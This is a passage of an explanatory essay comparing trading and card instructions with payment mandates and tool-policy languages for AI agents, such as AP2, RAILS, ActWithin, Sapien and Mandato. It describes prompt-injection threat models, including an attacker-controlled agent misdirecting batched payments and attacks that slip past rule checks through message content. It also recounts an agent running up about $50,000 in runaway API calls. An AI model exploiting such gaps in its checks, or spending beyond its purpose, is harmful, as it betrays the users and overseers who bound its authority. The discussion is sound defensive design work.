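Market orders may persist partly because of the same effects. After the turmoil of August 24, 2015, representatives of investors, brokers and exchanges told the SEC's committee that they wanted market orders eliminated, according to Markets Media. A limit order with a generous limit does nearly the same job and rules out the worst prices. Yet "market" is still code 1, and Cboe still accepts it during regular hours. Its persistence is only weak evidence that it is the best available instruction.

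The same code can also mean different things in different systems. The FIX Trading Community defines GTX as "good till crossing", an order that lapses before an auction. FINRA's *Validation of Time in Force Code* (2015) shows that in reports to FINRA, GTX stood for "good through extended hours". A firm that copied GTX from one system to the other would have sent a valid code with the wrong meaning. FINRA later removed that value and had firms report trading sessions with a separate code.

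Even a written definition can mislead. The OnixS glossary defines "not held" as meaning that the broker "is not held to best execution requirements". Taken literally, that is wrong in the United States, where a not-held order doesn't remove the broker's duty of best execution. A customer and a broker can therefore disagree about that duty even when their systems process the code in the same way.

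### Who bears the loss

If a broker pays $50.40 a share on an order limited to $50, the breach is obvious and the loss is at least 40 cents a share. A company can likewise dispute a card charge that exceeds the authorized amount. Clear rules about losses should encourage people to rely on an instruction and give firms a reason to define it carefully. This explanation would be weaker if people also relied heavily on terms with no reliable legal definition.

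Traders used Direct Edge's price-sliding orders for more than four years while the filed rules were inaccurate. Some could manage without the rules because they had asked Direct Edge how the orders worked. Other members couldn't easily do the same, which is why the SEC insisted that technical specifications are no substitute for rules.

An organisation can write the vocabulary without accepting liability for losses. The FIX Trading Community provides its specification "as is", and users assume the entire risk. Exchange rules, securities law and contracts between the firms determine liability, and they can change without any change to an order's code. From December 7, 2026, for instance, Cboe will accept a pegged order without a limit price only during regular trading hours, but the order's code will still be P.

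### Cheap refusals

When a computer refuses a purchase, the principal usually still has the money and can try again. That makes it reasonable for the computer to fail closed, which means refusing an action when it can't evaluate a condition. If a term remained standard even though refusals did serious damage, that would show that stability doesn't depend on refusals doing little harm.

Blocking a needed trade or purchase can be expensive, but that affects whether an instruction suits a task more than whether its wording lasts. A stop-limit order can fail to sell in a falling market, which can be very costly, yet its code has never changed. The $1 card limits of 2025 interrupted medical research supplies, but nobody concluded that caps needed a new definition.

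They also create demand for further instructions. FIX 4.3 had four codes for canceling or reinstating an order after a system failure or a trading halt. The latest version has nine because it also covers lost connections and adds the option to suspend an order. Canceling a waiting order to buy may be harmless, but canceling an investor's only protection against a price fall may not be. A computer can't distinguish the two cases unless the customer or the exchange has decided beforehand how to treat each.

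### Necessity and accident

Two successful vocabularies can't prove that all five features are necessary, but the exceptions help show what each feature does. For a computer to stop a breach before it happens, an instruction needs observable terms and an enforcement point. An instruction that passes between firms also needs shared definitions. Clear liability and refusals that do little harm matter less to the wording, but without them people have good reason to delegate only small amounts or nothing at all.

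Separate fields for price, time and handling also seem useful outside trading, because they let designers add a new condition without redefining the old ones. They help keep a vocabulary small but don't make any of its terms easier to check.

Other features look accidental. The code for a limit order is 2, but any other number would have worked. "Market on close" had its own code because of an older message format, and merchant codes are detailed for airlines and broad for restaurants because of what card networks once needed. Stop orders combine a trigger and a trade under one name, but a new system could separate them. These details are worth copying only if a system needs to connect to the existing ones.

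Someone designing a new instruction for a delegate can check it against five conditions:

1. Observable terms: can a computer determine from information it has at the time, and without trusting the delegate's own description, whether the proposed action meets each condition?
2. A single enforcement point: does one system see every action under the instruction, keep any running totals, and have the power to refuse?
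3. Shared meaning: do all the firms that handle the instruction interpret its words and codes in the same way, including what counts as a trigger?
4. Assigned losses: do the law and the contracts settle who pays if the delegate exceeds the instruction or the enforcement point fails?
5. Affordable refusal: can the principal tolerate a wrongly blocked action, or has the principal said what should happen instead?

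## What payment mandates for AI agents have taken over

Payment companies now face these design choices for AI agents. One example is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 and donated to the FIDO Alliance with the release of version 0.2. The alliance's working groups on agent authentication and on payments will continue developing the specification, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. AP2 has terms similar to most of the older ones that limit a single purchase, but it has no merchant categories, no triggers and no way to state how much discretion the agent has.

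### Open and closed mandates

AP2 uses two kinds of mandate. The checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and the payment mandate covers how much it pays and to whom. Either can be open, with constraints such as a maximum amount, or closed, for one final purchase.

A user who is present at checkout can look at the final cart and sign the closed mandates directly. For a purchase in the user's absence, the process has more steps:

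1. The agent turns the user's request into open mandates, which also name the agent's own cryptographic key so that no other agent can use them.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in a banking app, shows the terms to the user, who approves them. This software may not use a language model.
3. The agent finds a suitable purchase, and the merchant signs the final cart.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for that cart and signs them with its key.
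5. The user's credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandates and releases the payment details. The card network may check them too.
6. The merchant checks the checkout mandates against the cart, and its payment processor confirms that the payment details are for that cart.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads, such as a product page, contains hostile instructions. They therefore treat every language model in the process as a potential attacker and require the checks to run in deterministic code. A hijacked agent may still make bad choices, but only within the constraints.

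The merchant checks the products, and the wallet checks the amount and the payee. This protects the user's privacy, since the wallet doesn't need data on what the user bought, but it makes the product check depend on a company that profits from the sale. If the merchant gets that check wrong, the signed mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute. AP2 leaves the rules on who bears the loss to the payment networks.

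### Ten constraints and their older counterparts

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight constraints, and AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two more, allowed merchants and line items.

| AP2 constraint | Closest older term | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | Cap on each payment, or a limit price | Applies to the whole total, and can set a minimum |
| Budget | Monthly spending cap | Never resets |
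| Agent recurrence | Cap on the number of payments | Can also require a gap between payments |
| Execution date | Time in force | Can set an earliest date as well as a latest one |
| Allowed payees | Merchant-locked card | Can list several merchants |
| Allowed merchants | Merchant-locked card | The merchant does the checking |
| Line items | Named security and number of shares | Can list several acceptable products |
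| Allowed payment instruments | Choice of which card to hand over | Can list several cards or accounts |
| Allowed payment initiation providers | Choice of broker | Covers firms that start payments for the user |
| Reference | Order number attached to a card | Links the payment to a checkout mandate cryptographically |

The line items constraint is the biggest improvement over a company card. If the owner in the earlier example approves a specific chair by its product ID, an honest merchant's software will block the agent from buying a coffee table under that mandate.

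The cart must also contain the full quantity and nothing else. In AP2's example, the user wants one pair of shoes, in red or blue, and one pair of socks. The agent can't buy only the shoes, buy shoes in both colors, or split the list between two checkouts. The constraint therefore works like an all-or-none stock order.

A budget uses the same test as a monthly card cap, but its running total never resets. Suppose a user wants an agent to spend up to $200 a month on groceries for a year. A $200 budget would have to last all year, while a $2,400 budget would let the agent spend everything in January. The user could add a monthly recurrence limit and a $200 maximum per payment, but then the agent could shop only once a month. Signing 12 one-month mandates would work, but a company card needs only one setting.

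The recurrence rule is slightly ambiguous. It requires the maximum number of uses to be at least the number of "current occurrences". If that phrase means payments already made, a maximum of 12 would allow a thirteenth payment.

Budgets and recurrence limits need a record of earlier payments, and AP2 doesn't specify who keeps it. A wallet that handles every payment under the mandate could keep that record. If the payments are spread across several wallets or networks, the companies running them would need the kind of shared record that EMVCo has suggested.

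For a single purchase, the main safeguard against buying twice is in the agent's software. After submitting one closed mandate, the agent must not submit another under the same open mandate unless it receives a receipt showing that the first failed. Under AP2, developers are supposed to protect this step from the language model. Wallets and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. The issuer of a single-use card, by contrast, enforces the limit without relying on the agent.

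### "Buy these shoes when the price drops below $100"

This request is one of AP2's own examples. Suppose the user has chosen a model and size and trusts two shops.

| Part of the request | Constraint |
|---|---|
| "These shoes" | Line items: one pair with the right product ID |
| "Below $100" | Amount range: at most 9,999 cents |
| The two shops | Allowed merchants and allowed payees |
| This month only | An expiry date on both mandates |

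A reference constraint then ties the payment to the shoes, so that the agent can't use the $99.99 for something else.

The word "when" makes the request sound like an order with a trigger. A buy stop would wait for the price to rise, so the closest match is a market-if-touched order, which waits for the price to fall and then buys at any price.

| Price of the shoes | Total at checkout | Mandate | Order triggered by a price below $100 |
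|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $120 | $127 | Refused | Not triggered |
| Falls to $95 | $102 | Refused | Buys for $102 |
| Falls to $95, but is back at $110 by checkout | $117 | Refused | Buys for $117 |
| Falls to $89 | $96 | Approved | Buys for $96 |

The third row shows why the mandate is like a limit order. The wallet compares the proposed payment only with the maximum, so it makes no difference whether the price was lower earlier. The mandate doesn't require the price to drop, so if the total was already $96 when the user signed, the agent could buy the shoes immediately.

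In the second row, the mandate differs from the request. The shoes cost less than $100, but the amount range applies to the total, including shipping. Raising the maximum to $106.99 would fix this, but a shop with free shipping could then charge $106 for the shoes.

A stock exchange fills an order automatically when the price is right, but nobody does this for a mandate. The agent has to notice the offer, and if it misses a one-day sale, no system records a failure. The wallet will approve a $99 purchase even when another shop is charging $80 for the same item. A broker would owe the customer best execution, but AP2 has no such rule for agents.

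AP2's other example is harder to express. The user wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000. The quantity and the $1,000 limit are easy to specify, but the constraint on products needs product IDs, and the user may not know the seats' IDs before the sale. If a merchant can't tell whether it can meet a request, it can ask the user to come back and confirm, but the good seats may be gone by then.

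### Categories, triggers and discretion

An AP2 mandate can name merchants but not types of merchant. A company that wants an agent to buy fuel for its drivers would have to list every acceptable filling station, whereas a card can allow the category code for fuel pumps. Naming merchants avoids the problem of wrong category codes and is practical when the user already has a shop in mind. It is less useful when the agent's job includes finding a new supplier.

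The lack of triggers matters less, because the agent can watch for an event and then propose a purchase. For example, a user can ask the agent to buy a generator if a storm warning is issued, and the agent can check the forecast. However, no AP2 constraint lets the wallet confirm that there was a warning. The closest is the earliest execution date, which blocks payments before that date but does not trigger one.

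AP2 also has nothing like the not-held instruction, which records that a customer has given the broker discretion. The agent may do anything the constraints allow. If the user lists red and blue shoes but would take blue only as a last resort, the mandate doesn't record that preference. It doesn't record whether the agent should compare shops or take the first acceptable offer, either. A record of that instruction would be useful in a dispute, even though a computer couldn't check how well the agent had compared the shops.

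As of late August 2026, AP2's documentation still mixed whole cents with decimal amounts. It defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, but the example given is 100.50. A longer example correctly uses 20000 for $200. For budgets, the maximum is defined only as a "number", and the example is 1000.00, presumably meaning $1,000. A wallet that reads dollars as cents will refuse purchases the user wanted. Reading cents as dollars is more dangerous, because a $100 maximum written as 10000 becomes $10,000.

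### What happens to an unknown constraint

Developers can add missing terms to AP2 as new constraints. Each needs a unique name, a data format and a procedure for evaluating it. Existing software won't recognize a new constraint, so AP2 requires software to treat any unknown constraint as failed.

Suppose the user adds a newly defined constraint to the shoe mandate, requiring the shop to accept returns for 30 days. If a shop's older software ignored the constraint, the agent could buy shoes that the user can't return. Under AP2's rule, the software instead refuses the purchase and reports an "unresolved constraint". The user can still complete the purchase by coming back and approving the final cart directly.

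Failing closed makes it safe to add new terms, but it also slows their adoption. If a user adds the returns constraint today, every shop may refuse the mandate, leaving the user to approve each purchase in person. Naming errors can also cause refusals. The link between payment and checkout is "payment.reference" in one part of AP2's documentation and "mandate.payment.reference" in another. A wallet that recognizes only one of these names should refuse a mandate that uses the other.

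Shared terms reduce this problem, and the payment companies seem to be converging on them. In March 2026 Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as a tamper-resistant record that links the cardholder's identity, their instructions and the resulting purchase. Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, wrote that it was aligned with AP2 but could work with other protocols. Mastercard published the specification and some initial code, and planned to add Verifiable Intent to Agent Pay, its service for purchases by AI agents.

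The terms in Mastercard's Verifiable Intent format include allowed merchants, line items, allowed payees, amount ranges, budgets and recurrence, all of which AP2 also has. The list comes from *Verifiable Intent* (Borthwick and Msebenzi, 2026), an Internet-Draft that is named after the format and proposes additional terms.

### Conditions that an outsider confirms

The existing constraints describe the purchase. Borthwick and Msebenzi want mandates to also cover the circumstances, such as whether a stock exchange is open or whether a wallet still has enough money. An agent could hold a valid mandate to buy shares while the exchange has halted trading, and the terms on price and quantity would not reveal the problem.

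Under the draft, an outside party observes such a condition and signs a timestamped statement called an attestation. Neither the agent nor the merchant can vouch for the condition. The mandate specifies where to get the attestation, how old it may be and whose signature to accept. Every one of these environmental conditions must hold, and the verifier checks them before the ordinary payment constraints.

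If the age limit is too long, the verifier can accept a statement that is no longer true. Suppose a mandate accepts statements up to 60 seconds old, and an attester signs a statement at 3:59:30 p.m. that the market is open. The market closes at 4:00. At 4:00:20 the statement is 50 seconds old, so the verifier accepts it. A 15-second limit would prevent this, but the agent would have to get new statements more often. The first version of the draft, from May 2026, required every mandate to set its own age limit and banned default values. Borthwick and Msebenzi considered outdated statements the main weakness of such constraints.

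The draft would let a wallet confirm the storm warning in the generator example if somebody defined a suitable constraint and a trusted weather service signed the attestation. Unlike a stop order's trigger, which stays in effect after the price recovers, the environmental condition has to hold when the agent buys, according to a recent enough statement.

Borthwick and Msebenzi also require software that doesn't recognize an environmental constraint to reject the whole mandate. They are stricter than AP2 about failed conditions, any of which is "terminal for the mandate". Read literally, this means an agent that tries to buy shares a minute before the market opens can't use the same mandate a minute later. That seems too harsh for a condition that changes every day.

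The proposal is an early-stage Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The current version, the third, is dated August 27, 2026, and expires on February 28, 2027. As of late November, no part of the IETF had adopted it. The draft contains only the general framework, and separate documents define the market and wallet constraints. Borthwick has disclosed a patent that covers the wallet check but, according to the disclosure, not the market check or the framework.

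### Cards for agents

A company can avoid most of these new formats by giving the agent a payment card. Stripe applies the same category rules and spending caps to agents as to human cardholders. In one of its examples, an agent that books travel has a card that works only for airlines and hotels. In another, the card is capped at $100 per payment and $1,000 a month.

Ramp, which provides corporate cards, publishes a block-list instead. Its *Limits & restrictions* lists 13 merchant category codes that are blocked on its agent cards, including those for betting, pharmacies, dating services and securities brokers. A block-list leaves an agent freer to find new suppliers but does little to keep it on task, so an agent that is supposed to book flights could buy furniture.

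Ramp limits its agent cards to one-time purchases. As of July 2026, merchants could not charge a saved card later, which ruled out subscriptions and usage-based bills, including those for AI services. The cards also didn't support 3D Secure, an extra identity check for online payments. That affected purchases in places including much of Europe, India, Japan and Australia.

| | AP2 mandate | Agent card |
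|---|---|---|
| Exact product | Yes, by product ID | Usually not visible to the issuer |
| Type of merchant | No | Yes, by category code |
| Monthly total | A new mandate for each month | One setting |
| Where it works | Merchants that support AP2 | Most merchants that accept cards |

A company can combine mandates with card controls because AP2 works with ordinary cards. If an agent uses a Stripe card to pay for a purchase under a mandate, the merchant can check the product and the card issuer can enforce the monthly cap. The issuer's category rules still apply.

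### The wrong part for $40,000

A purchase can pass all these checks and still be a mistake. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that reads a specification, decides that a $40,000 part meets it and pays. If the agent misread the specification, the company has bought the wrong part, even if the seller is honest and delivers exactly what the agent ordered.

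Naming the part in a mandate might not prevent a wrong purchase. Under AP2, the agent drafts the list of acceptable products, and a busy manager may approve it without checking each product against the specification. The agent could then buy a product that doesn't meet the specification, even though its ID, price and seller all match the mandate. Line items do protect the company if the agent or the shop substitutes another product after approval.

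RAILS is a proposed system for deciding whether an agent's purchase met its purpose. Before the agent acts, the parties sign a list of acceptance criteria and agree on what kinds of evidence will count. Afterwards, a panel of checkers, which can include ordinary programs, language models and people, compares the result with the criteria. The payment can stay provisional until the panel reaches a decision and any appeal period ends.

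The design guarantees that no significant payment decision rests on evidence below the agreed standard. Good evidence can still lead to a wrong decision, and somebody has to write the criteria. A laboratory can test a criterion such as "withstands 200°C", but if the criterion is that someone with a bad back can use a chair all day, the best evidence may come from sitting in it for a week.

### A batch of valid payments

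Payments that are each valid on their own can also be wrong together. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) describes an agent that has to make four payments, of $12, $4, $4 and $4 (the currency is added here). The company has approved the original recipient and one alternative for each payment, but allows at most one switch across the four. The company later decides to switch the recipient of the $12 payment. All four payments are due before the payment system can verify that decision, and an attacker controls the agent.

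The company could limit switches by capping the total paid to alternative recipients. The cap has to be at least $12, or the correct switch would fail. The attacker can then send $12 to the original recipient, who should no longer get it, and send the three $4 payments to the wrong people without exceeding the cap. A limit of one payment to an alternative recipient works better.

| Limit on payments to alternative recipients | What the attacker can misdirect | Total |
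|---|---|---|
| $12 in total | The $12 payment and all three $4 payments | $24 |
| One payment | The $12 payment and one $4 payment | $16 |

No rule can guarantee a loss below $16 unless it blocks a plan the company approved or the system gets more information in time. Keeping the $12 recipient and switching one of the $4 recipients was an approved plan, so the system can't tell the attack from an honest payment run. More generally, if each alternative recipient would get the same amount as the original one and the company allows q switches, the worst loss under the count limit is the sum of the 2q largest payments, or of all payments if there are fewer than 2q.

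The advantage is usually smaller than in this example. Zheng and colleagues tested batches of 16 to 64 payments in which a quarter of the recipients could change. The count limit reduced the total worst-case loss by 16–17% with simulated bank transactions and by 10–13% with amounts from a second test set. When they kept that set's original payment sequences and allowed one switch, the reduction was 2.7%. If all the payments are the same size, the two limits do equally well. If the payments can wait until the system verifies the company's decision, the loss in the model falls to zero.

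AP2 has budgets and limits on the number of payments, but neither can identify which payments in a batch were switched. The researchers didn't test their method with AP2, and AP2's rule against overlapping mandates might prevent some of these attacks.

### Permissions that outlast the payment

Cryptocurrency payments require translating the mandate the user approves into a different object that the user's wallet signs. The mandate names a merchant, an amount and a deadline, but the effect of the signed object depends on the code that later processes it.

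*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent pay a coffee company up to $25 by Friday. The agent asks the wallet to sign a "permit" that shows the right company, amount and deadline. But a permit only creates an allowance, and the deadline limits when the permit can be submitted, not when the allowance can be spent. A thief who steals the company's cryptographic key a month later could send the user's $25 to anyone.

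The researchers generated 2,130 objects for a wallet to sign, ran programs that tried to misuse them, and found that 1,680 allowed at least one transfer outside the user's terms. Of these, 265 passed both a check of the displayed terms and a check against a list of approved addresses. Simulating the intended payment missed 840 of the 1,680, partly because creating an allowance doesn't change the user's balance. The researchers chose which kinds of faulty objects to include, so these figures don't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

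Their own checker, Closure, works out the recipients, total amount and time period that an object would allow, then compares them with the mandate. It rejected all 1,680 faulty objects and accepted the other 450. Its median decision time was at most 12 microseconds for each type of object. It fails closed on unfamiliar code by treating it as able to send the money anywhere.

Some types of object can express the mandate properly, such as the one in AP2's sample code for crypto payments, which fixes the recipient, the amount and the period in which the transfer can happen. AP2 mandates identify merchants but not their crypto addresses, as You and colleagues note, so the wallet still has to confirm that the recipient's address belongs to the merchant.

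## Using these instructions for acts that are not purchases

Payment mandates cover what an AI agent buys, but companies also want agents to run cloud servers, send email, change software that customers are using, and share personal data. For these tasks, a company could reuse the form of a financial instruction and change its terms. For example, "at most $500 a month" would become "at most 20 messages a day", which still sets a maximum for a period but counts messages instead of dollars.

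Every form discussed so far has an equivalent in all four tasks.

| | Cloud servers | Email | Live software | Personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 10 servers at once | 20 messages a day | New version goes to 5% of users | 50 customer records |
| Expiry | Shut down at 6 p.m. | No messages after Friday | No changes after 4 a.m. | Recipient's access ends in 30 days |
| Allow-list | Two types of server | Listed contacts | One named program | Named recipients and types of data |
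| Trigger | Add a server when the others are 80% busy | Reply when a customer writes | Undo the change if errors exceed 1% | Share once the customer consents |
| Discretion | Which jobs to run first | What to write | How to fix a bug | Which records are relevant |
| A computer can check | Number, type, running time and load | Count, addresses and time | Program, share of users and error rate | Recipient, types of data and recorded consent |
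| It can't check | Whether a job is worth running | Whether a message is wise | Whether the fix will cause trouble later | What the recipient does with a copy |

A computer can check the first four instructions in every column, but how much harm they prevent depends on the task.

### Cloud servers: hard limits and late alerts

Running servers is the task closest to spending, because cloud providers meter what customers use and charge for it. Google Cloud has allocation quotas, which limit how much of a resource a customer can hold, such as the number of virtual servers, and rate quotas, which limit how fast a customer can use one. In most cases, Google Cloud blocks a request that would exceed a quota, and the task fails.

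A quota limits only quantity, but combined with a price and an expiry, it also limits cost. Ten servers at $2 an hour for five hours can't cost more than $100, just as the number of shares and the limit price cap the cost of a stock order. Quotas generally apply to a single project, so an agent with access to two projects can use both quotas, like an employee with two cards.

Many customers rely instead on a budget alert, which only sends a warning. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, updates its budget information up to three times a day, typically 8–12 hours apart. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. An accounting agent kept trying to fix a corrupted value and made more than 15,000 paid requests in under an hour, costing about $50,000. If nobody had stopped it, at that rate it would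 have spent about $400,000 by the time an alert arrived eight hours later.

Providers have begun to offer caps that stop spending, though not instantly. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* describes a monthly spending cap for its Gemini AI models that takes effect after a delay of about 10 minutes. The customer pays for any use during the delay, which would come to more than $8,000 at the accounting agent's rate.

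Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a broader version, which applies to one service in one project and is available for four services. It pauses new requests but lets those already in progress finish. Servers and storage that are already active keep running and adding charges. A customer can lift the cap to finish an urgent job, but it then won't trigger again that month unless they raise the amount, so lifting it for one job may leave the agent without a cap for weeks.

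*A billing alert is not a spending limit* (Heaton, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amazon announced a spending limit that pauses a whole project. In October, the limit was still available to only some customers. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, disables an account that has used up its free credit, but Microsoft's *Azure spending limit* says customers who pay as they go can't set such a limit.

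A server that a budget rule shuts down may not stay off. AWS warns that if the server belongs to a group that adjusts its own size, the software that manages the group will restart the server or launch a replacement. The rule and the software both follow the customer's instructions, but they work independently of each other. To keep the server off, the customer also has to remove the software's permission to start it.

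Software that watches an agent directly can react faster than a billing system. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's resource use after every action. It can enforce limits on the number of actions, total cost and time taken by stopping the agent before its next action. It can't interrupt an action already under way, so a single expensive request can still exceed the budget.

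### Twenty emails a day

That weakness is much more serious for email. Suppose a company lets an agent send at most 20 messages a day to listed contacts until 5 p.m. on Friday. Let k be the number of messages sent so far that day, R the recipients of the proposed message, L the list of contacts, t the current time and T the deadline. The company's mail server sends the message only if:

- k + 1 ≤ 20
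- every recipient in R is on the list L
- t ≤ T

A user can limit an agent's email with a cap on the number of transactions, an allow-list and a time in force. The mail server can check all three without an AI model, and it is a single enforcement point as long as the agent has no other way to send messages.

The company still has to define some of the words before the agent starts work, though the answers are straightforward. A message to 15 people could count as one message or 15. A listed address might belong to a mailing list with 400 members. "A day" needs a time zone.

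Suppose the company has settled them and the agent proposes five messages on Thursday.

| Proposed message | Mail server | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd: tells a customer that a meeting is at 3 p.m. | Sends | Useful |
| 8th: sends a customer the payroll file instead of an invoice | Sends | Exposes every employee's salary |
| 20th: accepts a supplier's $90,000 offer | Sends | May commit the company to the deal |
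| 21st: tells the supplier that the acceptance was a mistake | Blocks | Leaves the mistake uncorrected |
| 22nd: warns a new customer about a dangerous product | Blocks | Leaves the customer at risk |

The eighth message meets every condition but could do more damage than the other 19 the server sends that day. If the supplier reasonably believes that the agent is authorized to accept offers, the company might have to honor a deal the agent accepted by mistake. A mistake in the 20th message could be just as serious, and the daily cap on messages would then block the agent's attempt to correct it.

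A payment cap works because each request includes the amount of money that could leave the account. The cap limits the price of a purchase, though not any further damage it does, such as a faulty part ruining a machine. A cap of 20 emails a day limits the total daily harm only to 20 times the harm of the worst possible email, and that harm can't be determined from the request the mail server receives. Lowering the cap to one email a day would not make the worst possible email any less harmful.

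A lower cap would make a bad message less likely. If each message independently had a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, an agent that sent 20 a day would have a 63% chance of making at least one from Monday to Friday. At five a day, the chance would be 22%. The cap also works well against harms whose size grows with the number of messages. If an attacker took control of the agent to send fraudulent emails to 5,000 strangers, the cap and the contact list would block nearly all of those emails.

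Experimental evidence suggests that the main gap in such rules is the content of the actions they permit. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, tested a system that writes rules for each task and checks an agent's actions against them, assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent. On two sets of test tasks, 82% and 84% of the attacks that got past the rules depended on meaning, which ordinary code couldn't judge. Usually the attack was in something the agent wrote, such as a file or the body of a message. The 82% figure partly reflects the choice of attacks, since 36% of the successful attacks in that set had the same goal of making the agent output a particular sentence.

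A company can reduce the gap by limiting what the agent may write. For example, appointment reminders could use a fixed template in which the agent fills in only the date and time. The worst message it could send is then a reminder with the wrong appointment, so a cap of 20 messages limits the harm much as a cap on payments does. For messages that need original writing, a second AI model could check the content. In one example from Tiffany and colleagues, the rules fix the recipient, and a model checks whether the email faithfully summarizes a document. An attacker might fool that model, but the email could still go only to the permitted recipient.

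### Software changes and personal data

With live software, a company can often choose a cap that limits the harm. If a new version reaches only 5% of users, a fault that makes the program crash will affect at most 5% of them. A cap on the number of lines changed would be much less useful, because one wrong line can break a program.

The 5% cap does not always limit the damage, because the faulty version might delete records in a database that all users share. Knight Capital's losses began with old code on one of its eight servers, which was enough because that server could send an unlimited number of orders to the market.

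The instruction to undo a change if errors exceed 1% resembles a stop order, and the company likewise has to define what triggers it. A fault might push the error rate to 3% for one minute but only to 0.4% on average over ten, so whether the change is undone depends on the period the company chooses. Some faults would never trigger the instruction because they produce no errors, as when a shop's new software charges every customer the wrong price.

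Personal data is harder to measure. The job titles of 1,000 employees may already be public, while one medical record could get someone fired. An allow-list helps more than a cap because it can permit job titles and exclude diagnoses. But checking each type of data separately can miss combinations, such as a birth date and a postal code, which may each seem harmless but can together identify a person.

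An expiry date is also weaker for data access than for a payment card. A company can close a recipient's access after 30 days, but it can't make the recipient forget what they read or delete a copy they saved. The enforcement point controls only the first transfer, so the company's system may never detect it if the recipient passes the data to someone else.

### "As needed" on a hospital ward

Doctors have long left conditional instructions for nurses. An as-needed order (PRN, from the Latin *pro re nata*) tells a nurse to give a drug when a patient has a certain symptom. Like a stop order, it stays dormant until something happens, but its trigger, unlike a stop order's, often depends on someone's judgment, such as whether a patient is "agitated".

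In *Lost in Translation*, Ripoche, Rodier and colleagues (2026) examined how consistently clinicians understand as-needed drug orders. They collected the prescriptions of 316 patients aged 65 or older at a French hospital, on one day per ward in spring 2025, and found 1,035 such orders. Nurses and doctors from three kinds of ward, and a pharmacist, independently judged whether the wording was clear enough for someone to give the drug safely.

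All the raters approved the wording of only 51.3% of the orders. The pharmacist approved 65%, the nurses 80–88% and the doctors 72–90%. Kappa, a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.28 to 0.36, depending on the ward. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

The raters had no checklist, so some of their disagreement may come from different standards of clarity rather than different readings of an order. The study covered one hospital and did not examine whether nurses gave the drugs correctly. Still, it suggests that people can use instructions daily for years without agreeing on what they mean.

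The raters did agree on every insulin order that followed a written protocol, although the sample contained only 27 insulin orders in total. Nurses can measure blood sugar, so a protocol can give exact levels for each dose. Orders for sedatives and sleeping pills were much less likely to be clearly worded. Ripoche and colleagues suggest that the need for these drugs is harder to assess than the need for laxatives or painkillers, for which there are often standard measures.

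None of the 1,035 orders had a stop date. In long-term care they had lasted an average of 263 days, like good-till-canceled orders that someone left open and forgot. An expiry date is one of the easiest financial terms to copy, because a computer could require one on every order.

Some orders also give the nurse discretion over the dose, much as a customer can let a broker choose the price. An order might permit 2 to 4 milligrams of a painkiller. *Practical Considerations of PRN Medicines Management* summarizes a survey of 602 American nurses on how they would carry out such orders for opioids. The nurses mostly chose appropriate answers, and those who had taken courses in pain management did better. They considered the patient's pain, sedation, breathing and response to earlier doses. Professional training can therefore supply some of what the order leaves out, but it doesn't let a computer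 check the order.

Under a "hold if" order, by contrast, the nurse gives a drug on schedule unless a condition is met, such as blood pressure below a certain level. This makes it harder to fail closed, because if the blood pressure monitor breaks, either giving the drug or skipping it could be dangerous. Similarly, if an AI agent has instructions to keep a software update running unless errors exceed 1%, someone has to decide what it should do when the error monitor stops working.

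### Policy languages for agents' tools

AI agents act through tools, which are functions such as "send email" or "transfer money". Researchers have developed policy languages for writing rules that software checks before an agent uses a tool. These languages include many of the kinds of instruction that brokers and card issuers use.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a language whose rules allow or forbid a tool depending on the details of the request. A rule could allow only transfers of up to $100 to a named supplier. Progent blocks anything that no rule allows and can pass a blocked request to the user. Its rules therefore include allow-lists and caps on single actions, but not running totals or expiry dates, because they depend only on the current request.

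The rules in *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) are closer to conditional orders. Each has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, a proposed bank transfer triggers the rule. The software then checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. Other triggers are outside events, such as rain starting while a self-driving car is on the road. If no rule applies, the action goes ahead, so AgentSpec works more like a block-list than an allow-list.

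Several languages from 2026 add memory of earlier actions. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) used Cedar, an established language for access rules that by design keeps no record of past requests, and found this lack of memory limiting for agents whose tasks have several steps in a particular order. The rules in *LEANGUARD* (2026) can require an agent to read a file before changing it, or stop it from making the same change twice even if it isn't sure the first attempt worked.

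The rules in Sapien, the system Tiffany and colleagues tested, can also depend on what the agent has learned, so nobody has to know a payment's recipient or amount in advance. If a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the rules can require it to read the list of transactions first, and then allow a payment only to a sender on that list for the amount they sent.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) comes closest to the full financial vocabulary. A principal signs a mandate that lists permitted tools, acceptable ranges for each request, quotas and a period of validity. The mandate also marks each kind of action as automatic, forbidden or subject to a person's confirmation. The email instruction fits easily. The tool is "send email", the recipients come from a fixed list, the quota is 20 a day, and the mandate expires on Friday. Racioppi acknowledges that such constraints "bound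 *authority*, not *judgment*", so the payroll message would still go out.

| Financial form | Examples in policy languages |
|---|---|
| Allow-list | Progent and Mandato block tools that no rule allows |
| Cap on one action | Progent can compare an amount with a maximum |
| Running total | Mandato has quotas, and *LEANGUARD* can allow an action only once |
| Expiry | Mandato has a period of validity |
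| Trigger | AgentSpec responds to events |
| Grant of discretion | Mandato marks which permitted actions can run without confirmation |

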